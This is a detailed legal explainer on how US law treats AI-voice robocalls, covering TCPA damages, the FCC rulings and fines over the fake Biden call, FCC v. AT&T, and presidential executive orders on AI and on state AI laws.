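The TCPA lets a person who receives an illegal call recover actual losses or $500, whichever is more, for each violation. A court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. The table applies those amounts to a caller who makes 10,000 AI-voice calls, each to a different person.

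| The 10,000 calls | Damages at $500 a call | Most a court could award, at $1,500 a call |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders to mobile phones, every recipient consented | $0 | $0 |
| The same calls, no recipient consented | $5 million | $15 million |
| The same calls, 500 recipients had not consented | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Political messages to landlines, no consent, within the conditions of the 1992 exemption | $0 | $0 |

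The technology is identical in all four rows. If the headline were the rule, every row would look like the second.

The totals assume that everyone entitled to sue does so, which in practice requires a class action. If 200 of the 10,000 unconsenting recipients sued on their own, the caller would owe $100,000 at the basic rate. Most people won't hire a lawyer over $500, which is why class actions account for so much of the statute's deterrent effect. The FCC can also impose fines of more than $23,000 a call, according to Swenson's 2024 story, but that money goes to the government.

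Under a regulation that the FCC adopted in 2024, people may withdraw their consent to robocalls by any reasonable method, so a caller that had consent from everyone on its list in January may no longer have it by June.

### The ruling's force in court

*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the June 2025 decision that freed trial courts from having to follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA, began when a medical practice sued over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the lawsuit, the FCC decided in a separate proceeding that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge felt bound by that decision because of the Hobbs Act, which gives appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of certain agency orders. The Supreme Court held that the Hobbs Act does not require trial courts to follow the agency's interpretation in an ordinary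 lawsuit.

Unlike that outcome, which helped a plaintiff, the next two helped defendants. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* and rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing calls. Congress had required "prior express consent", which people can give by stating it aloud. A federal trial court in Maryland took the same view the following month in *Bradley v. DentalPlans*.

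If the 10,000 AI calls were sales calls to mobile phones and every recipient had agreed to them only by telephone, the caller would face $5 million to $15 million in damages under the FCC's regulation. In a Texas federal court, it would now owe nothing for lacking written consent. Judges outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi can disagree with the Fifth Circuit, and the Maryland decision binds no other court, so a company that calls nationwide still has good reason to get signed consent.

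The most careful paragraph in the 2024 release covered written consent for telemarketers, but courts have cut back that requirement.

*Bradford* also upsets the usual ranking of legal instruments. The FCC adopted the written-consent requirement in 2012 as a legislative rule, after public comment. Its ruling on AI voices is a declaratory ruling, which is a weaker instrument. If the stronger one fell, the weaker one might seem likely to fall too.

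### Why the AI reading may survive on the statute's own words

The FCC's position on AI voices probably isn't doomed, because it applies a word that Congress put in the statute, whereas the agency's written-consent rule added a requirement that Congress had left out. A judge can decide from the TCPA's text, without relying on FCC 24-17, whether computer-generated speech is an "artificial or prerecorded voice". It is difficult to see what else an artificial voice would be. "Artificial" must also cover something that "prerecorded" does not, or Congress would have had no reason to write both, and the obvious candidate is speech that a machine produces without a recording of a person.

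The commissioners referred to "court decisions" in the plural, but they had only one judicial statement to cite. In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". This supports the FCC's position less than it appears to, because *Trim* was about text messages, which the court held do not use a voice at all. The court mentioned AI as an illustration and did not have to decide whether AI voices are artificial.

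A defendant could argue that AI agents fall outside the statute's purpose. In 1991 people objected to machines that talked at them and could not be interrupted, whereas an AI agent can listen, answer and hang up when asked. But when Congress passed the statute, it recorded a finding that people regard "automated or prerecorded telephone calls" as a nuisance regardless of the content or the caller, and an AI agent is certainly automated.

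A second argument relies on the statute's wording and would work, if at all, only for landlines. The TCPA's residential provision forbids using an artificial voice "to deliver a message" without consent, and a defendant could claim that a conversation does not deliver a message. The provision on mobile phones covers any non-emergency call made using an artificial voice and does not mention a message, so the argument would not apply there.

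The most serious warning for the FCC is *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which shows that judges will not update the TCPA to fit new technology. In another part of the statute, Congress had defined an "automatic telephone dialing system" by reference to random or sequential number generators, and the Supreme Court held the plaintiffs to that definition even though dialling technology had moved on. However, as the FCC observed in its ruling, Congress left "artificial" and "prerecorded voice" undefined, so a court would rely on their ordinary meaning, which favours the FCC.

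A judge can reach the FCC's result without deferring to the agency, which makes the FCC's reading of the statute stronger after *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*. The result is less certain in borderline cases, such as a live speaker who uses software to alter their voice. In those cases, a judge would owe the ruling respect but would not have to defer to it.

### Proposals that bound nobody

The FCC made two more AI announcements in the summer of 2024, both of them proposals. One of them, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), is easy to confuse with the February ruling because it has almost the same title and is in the same docket. The Federal Register lists its type of action as "Proposed rule".

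The proposal would have required callers to tell people when a call used AI, which the February ruling did not require. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, and Consumer Reports supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. AARP thought a disclosure would make people more alert to fraud, while political consultants fought the proposal.

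The other proposal would have required political advertisements on television and radio to disclose AI-generated content. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to seek public comment on it, as Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* (2024) reports. That vote did not adopt a rule, though it is easy to mistake for one that did.

Neither proposal has had much visible effect. The Dispute Index's October 2026 summary of American law on deepfakes listed federal rules on AI robocalls and intimate images and state laws on political deepfakes, but no federal rule on political broadcasting. In September 2026, the FCC's definition of "robocall" still used the terms of the 1991 statute and had no separate category for AI.

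That definition comes from a draft, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), which the agency posted on 9 September 2026. The draft looks like a finished order because it is titled "Report and Order" and is written in the commissioners' voice and in the present tense ("we modify our rules"). But the adoption date is blank. According to a footnote, the text is a draft for the meeting of 30 September, everything in it may change, and it "does not constitute any official action". This disclaimer goes further than the one on the FCC's news releases, because it means that no official action has happened yet.

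The draft matters to AI callers because it deals with withdrawing consent. Under the 2024 regulation, a person who tells a company to stop one kind of robocall withdraws consent for all of that company's robocalls that require it. Banks objected that a customer who opted out of payment reminders would also lose fraud alerts, and consumer groups largely agreed. The "stop all" provision was due to take effect on 11 April 2025. FCC staff delayed it for a year, then again until 31 January 2027, and the draft would replace it before any company had to follow it. In the summer of 2026, the provision still appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations as if it were in force.

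### The 2026 request to exempt political calls

A request the FCC considered in the autumn of 2026 shows how far the 2024 headline had strayed from the law. On 31 August the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the agency to let callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, "including an AI-generated voice", in noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The exemption would cover all political callers, provided they kept to the limits that already apply on landlines and the calls were free to the recipient. The group said it wanted to reach potential voters before the midterm elections, including in more languages, and argued that the current rules "chill important political speech".

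FCC staff opened the request for comment four days later. The Club for Growth had called its filing a petition for a waiver, but staff noted in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) that it was also asking for an exemption. An agency can waive its own regulation, but the consent requirement for mobile phones is also in the statute, and no agency can waive an Act of Congress. The FCC can, however, use a power that Congress gave it in the TCPA to exempt calls to mobile phones that are free to the recipient, on conditions that protect privacy. It had used that power before, for messages about package deliveries and for banks' fraud alerts.

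The FCC therefore has clearer power to exempt political AI calls than to tell courts that the statute restricts them. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court left agencies their discretion where Congress has expressly granted it, and Congress expressly allowed the FCC to make exemptions. A challenger would have to argue that the agency had neglected privacy or that the exemption was unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down an exception to the robocall law for collecting government debts, because it favoured some speech over other speech based on its content. An exemption for political calls alone might face the same objection.

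In *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that a ruling so near the election would open "a huge opportunity for abuse". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice worried about AI agents that converse with voters and make false promises on a candidate's behalf. Laws against deception and voter intimidation would still have applied. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, opposed the request. In a statement on 8 October, she described the 2024 ruling as confirming that AI-voice calls fall under the law and need consent, which is more exact than the release the agency had issued under a Democratic chair.

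The Club for Growth replied that its calls would not be robocalls, but they would be under the FCC's definition, which covers any call with an artificial voice. The group's better argument was that the rules were inconsistent, since unsolicited political calls with the same voices were already legal on landlines.

Swenson's 2026 story describes the law in two ways. Near the top, it correctly states that federal law bans most robocalls to mobile phones "unless the caller gets consent beforehand". Further down, it says the FCC's 2024 ruling "outlawed" robocalls made with voice-cloning tools. People had been using that description for more than two and a half years by then, and a reader who took it literally would not have understood why anyone was asking for a waiver of a consent requirement.

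The deadline for replies to the request was 19 October, fifteen days before the vote. Swenson had reported that a decision could come as soon as late October. On 20 October The Dispute Index still listed the petition as pending. Until the FCC grants the petition, the second row of the table applies to political calls like any others, and a campaign that sends 10,000 AI messages to mobile phones without consent risks $5 million in damages, or up to $15 million if a court finds that it acted knowingly. If an exemption were in force, a campaign that met its conditions would owe nothing.

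## What an announced FCC fine obliges anyone to pay

The FCC can announce a fine, state the amount and set a deadline, but the Supreme Court confirmed in June 2026 that nobody has to pay until the government wins a new trial in court. This applies to the best-known AI fine, $6 million for a robocall that imitated President Biden, which the consultant behind the call has refused to pay. By contrast, when a court awards damages under the TCPA, the caller owes the money.

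### From notice to collection

The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, calls these fines forfeitures. Under section 503, the FCC first sends a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the rules it suspects the recipient of breaking and the facts behind the suspicion. The recipient can answer in writing. If the answer doesn't persuade the commissioners, they issue a forfeiture order, a formal finding that the recipient is liable for a stated sum.

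The recipient can then pay and ask a federal appeals court to overturn the order. The court decides without a jury, relies on the evidence the FCC gathered, and defers to the agency's findings of fact.

The recipient's other option is to do nothing. Under section 504, the FCC may refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which can choose to sue within five years of the date of the order. If it sues, the recipient gets a trial "de novo", in which the court hears the whole case as if the FCC had never decided it.

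### Why the Supreme Court upheld the fines

In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies had sold the data, through intermediaries, to services such as roadside assistance. One buyer, Securus, helped law enforcement officers find people's phones, and a Missouri sheriff reportedly got locations by uploading irrelevant documents instead of a warrant.

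The companies paid, then appealed. They argued that the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil suits bars an agency from fining anyone without one. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties through its in-house process. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T, but the Second Circuit ruled against Verizon.

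The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC by 8 votes to 1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the fines are constitutional because the orders "did not create an obligation to pay". The FCC cannot seize a company's assets or place a lien on its property. Unpaid fines accrue no interest, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring them. The only legal effect of an order is that the Justice Department may sue. If the case goes to trial, the FCC's findings of fact have no effect, and the company can also challenge the FCC's legal conclusions. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties directly from a person's wages.

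AT&T and Verizon pointed to the mandatory language of section 503, which says that the FCC "determines" liability and "imposes" a penalty, and that an offender "shall be liable" to the United States. Roberts replied that the meaning of such words depends on the rest of the statute. Federal civil rights law, for example, says that an official who violates someone's rights "shall be liable" to that person, which means only that the victim can sue.

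The FCC therefore won by agreeing that its orders were less binding than they appeared. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that companies had long treated the orders as demands for immediate payment. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers* (2026), from the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, has an accurate headline, but someone who read only the headline could conclude that the FCC's fines had become harder to resist, although refusing to pay had just become safer.

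### The cost of refusing

The companies also argued that the consequences of refusing to pay left them no real choice. A company that paid gave up its right to a jury trial, but one that refused might wait years for a trial that never came, with an official finding of wrongdoing against it. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) quotes their point that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator".

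Roberts answered that section 504(c) bars the FCC from holding an unpaid fine against a company in its other proceedings. The agency may look at the underlying facts again, but the company can contest them from scratch. A lawsuit or an indictment can damage a company's reputation as much as an announced fine can, and nobody has a right to a jury at that stage. Courts also accept harder choices in criminal cases, where defendants plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. If the Justice Department never sues to collect the fine, there is no case for a jury to decide.

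This deals better with formal retaliation than with informal pressure. A phone company needs the FCC's goodwill on many matters, and it would struggle to prove that it had lost any of that goodwill by not paying a fine. The Court decided that this pressure is constitutional, but it can still be strong.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about how the process should work in future, but dissented because AT&T and Verizon had not been told about that process. In its orders, the FCC declared in bold capitals that each company was liable and that payment "shall be made" within thirty days. Its regulations also said that the penalty "must be paid". The FCC did mention a possible jury trial in the orders, but also argued there that it could impose the fines without one.

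Thomas also doubted that refusing to pay would have led to a full new trial in 2024. Several courts had limited what a defendant could dispute in these cases; the Fifth Circuit, for example, had allowed challenges only to the facts. No carrier had ever had a jury trial under section 504. The majority declined to speculate about where the government might have sued, because the companies had not raised the point.

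As the Congressional Research Service reads the dissent, Thomas would have refunded the companies and let them respond with a correct understanding of the law. The majority left open whether the orders had misled the companies into paying and whether they could get their money back in another proceeding. At oral argument, the government accepted that it "cannot mislead someone into waiving his jury trial rights".

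Thomas was right about how a reasonable company would have read the orders. The misleading sentence was in the orders themselves, so the usual advice to read the legal document and ignore the press release was not enough. Only someone who also read section 504 would have learned that payment was optional.

The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, but it cautions that trials are expensive and that companies may weigh the damage to their reputation. If more did refuse, the Justice Department, which has its own priorities, would have more say over which fines the government collects. The effect may reach beyond the FCC, since a brief in the case listed at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures.

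### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to likely Democratic voters in about an hour. A voice resembling President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and asked a New Orleans magician he knew to clone the voice for $150. Kramer chose the number that appeared on voters' phones. It belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, and she spent that evening and the next day correcting the message.

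The calls led to four sums of money, and the largest is not one that anybody must pay yet.

| Amount | Against | Legal basis | Is there a duty to pay? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Kramer | FCC forfeiture order | Not unless the government wins a trial | Kramer refuses to pay |
| $2 million | Lingo Telecom, a phone company | FCC notice of apparent liability | No | Replaced by a settlement |
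| $1 million | Lingo Telecom | Settlement with the FCC | Yes | Final instalment due August 2025 |
| $22,500 | Kramer | Federal court judgment for three voters | Yes | Kramer refuses to pay |

### Which rules Kramer and Lingo broke

Neither FCC case was based on the agency's ruling about AI voices. The law firm Covington noted on its blog, Inside Global Tech (2024), that the FCC had not accused Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA.

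The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) acknowledges that a violation does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer could have hired a human impressionist and still broken this law. The cloned voice was evidence that he meant to deceive voters and one reason for a larger penalty.

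The law allowed up to $14,067 per violation. The FCC started from $1,000 a call, its usual figure for mass spoofing, and doubled it because the misconduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. It then multiplied that by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. Counting all 9,581 calls would have brought the fine to about $19 million.

The FCC announced this fine twice. On 23 May 2024, the FCC (2024) led its news release with "deepfake, AI-generated voice cloning technology" but correctly described the $6 million as a proposed fine for apparent spoofing. Kramer confirmed receiving the notice but sent no defence. The commissioners adopted the final order on 26 September, with one dissent.

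Rosenworcel, the chairwoman, described the AI ruling, the tracing of the calls and the fine as successive steps in one response. A reader could easily think the FCC had fined Kramer under the ruling, but it issued the ruling 18 days after the calls. Rosenworcel also warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay". The order had the same wording as AT&T's, with payment due in thirty days, but added that an unpaid fine "may be referred" to the Justice Department. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reported that Kramer "must pay" within thirty days or the department "will" handle collection. The FCC's wording caused the "must pay" error, but Engadget itself changed "may" to "will".

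Lingo's case was about caller ID too. Phone companies must attach a digital rating to many calls to show how much they know about the caller. The highest rating, A, means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls without checking the number. It had relied on an assurance from Life Corporation, a customer of 16 years that transmitted the calls. When the FCC announced the proposed $2 million fine, it said this broke its authentication rules.

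The FCC already had a stronger way to pressure Lingo. On 6 February 2024 it had ordered the company to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and had told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to act within 48 hours. That would have left Lingo without a service to sell. Kramer, a political consultant, faced no such threat, which probably helps explain why Lingo settled and he did not.

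### A smaller penalty that binds

Lingo's settlement, a consent decree attached to the FCC's *Order* (2024) of 21 August, halved the proposed fine but created a binding duty to pay. Lingo agreed that the $1 million was a debt to the government. If it missed a payment, the whole balance would become due immediately, with interest at 4.75 percentage points above the prime rate. It also gave up its right to a new trial if the government sued to enforce the decree, and accepted three years of stricter checks on its customers.

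Lingo's $1,000,000 was due in four instalments over a year, the last of them $300,000 in August 2025. Only the first $100,000 had come due when Rosenworcel wrote in September 2024 of the carrier "ultimately paying $1,000,000". Insurance Journal (2025) wrote in December that Lingo had "agreed to pay" the money, which doesn't establish that the Treasury received all of it.

Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $6 million, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, and he was still refusing in December 2025. The Justice Department has until the end of September 2029 to sue. It would have to prove to a new jury that Kramer intended to defraud people or cause harm. His statement to investigators that using the party figure's number was "a deliberate move by me" would help the government's case. He would probably argue,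 as he did at his criminal trial, that he wanted to warn people about AI in politics.

### How the criminal and civil cases ended

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on every count, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.

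The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies in federal court. All three companies settled, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a page by Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. Kramer never responded, so the court entered a default judgment against him.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge found that each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under two state election laws. She recommended tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal made no difference, since a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge.

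The magistrate judge treated the findings in the FCC's $6 million order as "persuasive evidence" that Kramer had acted knowingly. That helped justify tripling the damages, which added $15,000 to the award. In the government's own suit to collect the fine, the court would give those findings no weight.

The TCPA accounts for $4,500 of the $22,500. Even that amount did not depend on the AI ruling, because the message was a recording. In explaining why Kramer was liable under the TCPA, the magistrate judge quoted the statute and did not cite the ruling.

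Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendations on 21 November 2025 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. The Center Square, a news service, reported that Kramer "will pay more fines", but the court had awarded damages, and he had not paid the first fine. He told reporters that he would not pay the voters either. Refusing to pay them is riskier than ignoring the FCC, because they already have a court judgment, which earns interest, and their lawyers have said they will consider further action if he doesn't pay.

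## Executive orders on AI and what they can change

An executive order directs only the executive branch, so a president who wants to change what companies or states do has to use a power Congress has already granted, withhold money the government may lawfully withhold, or win a lawsuit.

### What a president can order

Congress sometimes gives a power to the president by name, as it did in the Export Control Reform Act and in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government steer industry towards national defence. An executive order that uses such a power can bind companies, because the duties it imposes come from the statute. Without a statute, the order usually fails. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution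 had given him that power.

Agencies can also attach conditions to federal money, but only as far as Congress has left them discretion. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes a recent attempt that failed. Trump had ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement, and the Department of Transportation then required all its grant recipients to cooperate with that enforcement. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful because the grant statutes did not allow them, the department had acted arbitrarily, and the conditions violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions the government can place on its funding.

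A president generally can't override state law by signing an executive order. Congress can override it by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given the agency that authority.

Orders usually end with a clause like section 9(c) of the December 2025 order on state AI laws, under which the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". Officials still have to obey the order, although people sometimes take the clause as an admission that the order has no force. Only the president can make them obey, so a company can't go to court because an agency missed a deadline in the order. The clause doesn't shield agencies' later actions from lawsuits, so a state that loses a grant can still sue under the grant statute or the Constitution, as the states did in Rhode Island.

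### Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI safety

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed agencies to study, write or buy particular things. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government.

The few duties that Biden's executive order on AI placed on companies rested on the Defense Production Act. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are highly capable general models that could pose serious security risks. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the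 model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

The White House said in its fact sheet that these measures would ensure AI systems were safe before companies released them. That overstated the order, which required companies to hand over information but gave no official the power to block a release because of bad test results.

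The legal basis was also open to question. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from businesses, and Bullock calls its use on AI developers controversial. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Order 14179, he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. This second step was necessary because, as with the 2019 order on guidance, agencies' own documents survived the revocation. The White House budget office's 2024 rules on how agencies use AI stayed in place until the office replaced them in April 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up to test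 models, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI also remained available. The quarterly reporting rule, which would have affected companies most directly, never took effect.

### The December 2025 order and its headlines

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Order 14365 on state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), an opinion piece by Mike Masnick, collected headlines from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian reporting that the president had blocked states from regulating AI. But Barron's expected court battles, and NPR said the order was probably not legal.

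The headlines about *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) don't match its official text in the Federal Register, which does not declare any state law void. In the order, Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and that this standard must forbid conflicting state laws. Until that standard existed, officials were to "check the most onerous and excessive laws".

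Most of this overstatement came from the press, but the White House's title for the order is misleading in a different way. Bullock warns against taking "Ensuring a National Policy Framework" at face value, because the main aim was to remove state laws and "federal framework" had become a euphemism for that. The order's URL on the White House website is plainer and includes the words "eliminating state law obstruction".

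Masnick goes too far in the other direction by calling executive orders mere memos. The order contained threats, especially about money, that a state could reasonably worry about.

| What Trump ordered | Deadline | What officials had produced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | A task force, created on 9 January; in April the department joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado |
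| Commerce: a published list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently nothing |
| Commerce: a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Apparently no such notice |
| All agencies: a review of whether other grants could carry similar conditions | None | No sign by June 2026 that anyone had withheld money |
| FCC: a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Apparently nothing |
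| FTC: a policy statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | A proposed statement, in July |
| White House advisers: a recommendation for legislation | None | A framework, sent to Congress in March |

Much of this depended on the Commerce Department's list. The department was to use it to refer laws to the task force and to decide which states would lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period would start when the list was published. In a review published by the Washington Legal Foundation on 22 June (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline and that the missing list had left the FCC "in limbo".

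### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet access. About $21 billion of it is "non-deployment" money, left over after states pay for construction. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

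Bullock thinks this part of the order had the most potential to affect state legislation, but that nobody knows whether it is lawful. Congress set a formula for distributing the funds and did not authorise Commerce to withhold them over unrelated policies. Trump tried to link the funds to state AI laws by ordering Commerce to explain in its notice how a patchwork of those laws threatens broadband projects. It is hard to see how requiring AI developers to publish safety plans would prevent anyone from laying cable.

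However, the states would have a harder case than they had against the Department of Transportation. The broadband statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court hearing a challenge under that statute can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority under the statute or had violated the Spending Clause. Even a state that expected to win might drop a bill to avoid waiting years for its money. Large, wealthy states can afford that risk, but smaller conservative states with many rural residents may not be able to.

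Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, postponed its guidance on 6 March, five days before the deadline. On 3 September NTIA published a notice on a different question, directing some of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the agency will deal with other uses once it knows what this extra round costs. The round could take 277 days, which would run into June 2027.

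One outside estimate puts the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If that is right, the money Commerce could threaten to withhold would shrink to about $12 billion to $15 billion.

Commerce's delay has held up the money for every state, whether or not it regulates AI. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported on 30 September that six senators from both parties had urged the department to release its guidance. Some of the senators represent states that might never have appeared on the list.

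### The task force and Colorado's law

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Justice Department's task force in a staff memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* correctly stated that creating it changed no company's obligations and that only a court could stop a state from enforcing its law. But it wrongly added that Commerce must refer a law before the task force can challenge it. Section 3 of the order lets the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, including laws on Commerce's list "if appropriate", and the government did not wait for a list.

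Its target was Colorado, whose AI Act was the only state law the order named. The Act, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, would have required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to keep extensive records. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it.

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. The legislature then took up a narrower replacement, and by July the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called the Act "since-revised".

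Jung counts this as the task force's first win. It was a win for the law's opponents, but it is weak evidence of what the order achieved. A private company brought the case, and Colorado did not lose the constitutional argument by agreeing to a pause. The department did not claim that federal law had displaced Colorado's. It could probably have joined without the order too, since a 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General enter equal protection cases of general public importance. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the filing was part of the work under the order (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

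Colorado would probably have changed the Act without the federal filing, though the filing may have sped up the process. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the Act after signing it, and the legislature had already postponed it once, in 2025. The law firm Proskauer (2026) reported that efforts to amend and delay it further were under way before the department intervened, but that there was growing concern they might not succeed in time.

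The order does not appear to have ended or delayed any other state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. An Illinois bill that would make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors had reached the governor with nearly unanimous support. The order could still have discouraged particular bills. State bills had also become narrower, but the story links that to governors' earlier vetoes.

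The same story understated the government's legal action against state AI laws. It reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against such a law, although the Justice Department had joined the Colorado case seven weeks earlier. The report is accurate only for lawsuits the government started itself.

### The FCC and a disclosure standard

Trump told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A headline about FCC preemption is therefore premature, because the agency would have to open the proceeding, decide in favour of a standard, adopt it, and defend it in court.

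The last step would be the hardest. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI, and the FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports overriding state AI laws, as finding it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would read the Act without deferring to the FCC's interpretation.

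The idea predated the order. In September 2025 the FCC asked for comments on state laws in a way that suggested it might act against AI rules. More than twenty attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The laws at issue covered matters such as the use of AI to set rents and new kinds of consumer scam. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that the attorneys general argued none of these laws was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks.

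FCC Chairman Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding but said the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The proceeding appears not to have begun by December 2026. The FCC had not missed a deadline, because Commerce had not published its list.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump ordered the agency's chairman to explain when that prohibition overrides state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency issued a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, and invited comments until 31 July.

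In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that a company deceives its customers if it distorts an AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It said a state law that pushes companies to do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a state law gives way to federal law, even if Congress never said it would, when a company can't obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

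The FTC's example was Colorado's AI Act, and its announcement did not mention that the state had been replacing it.

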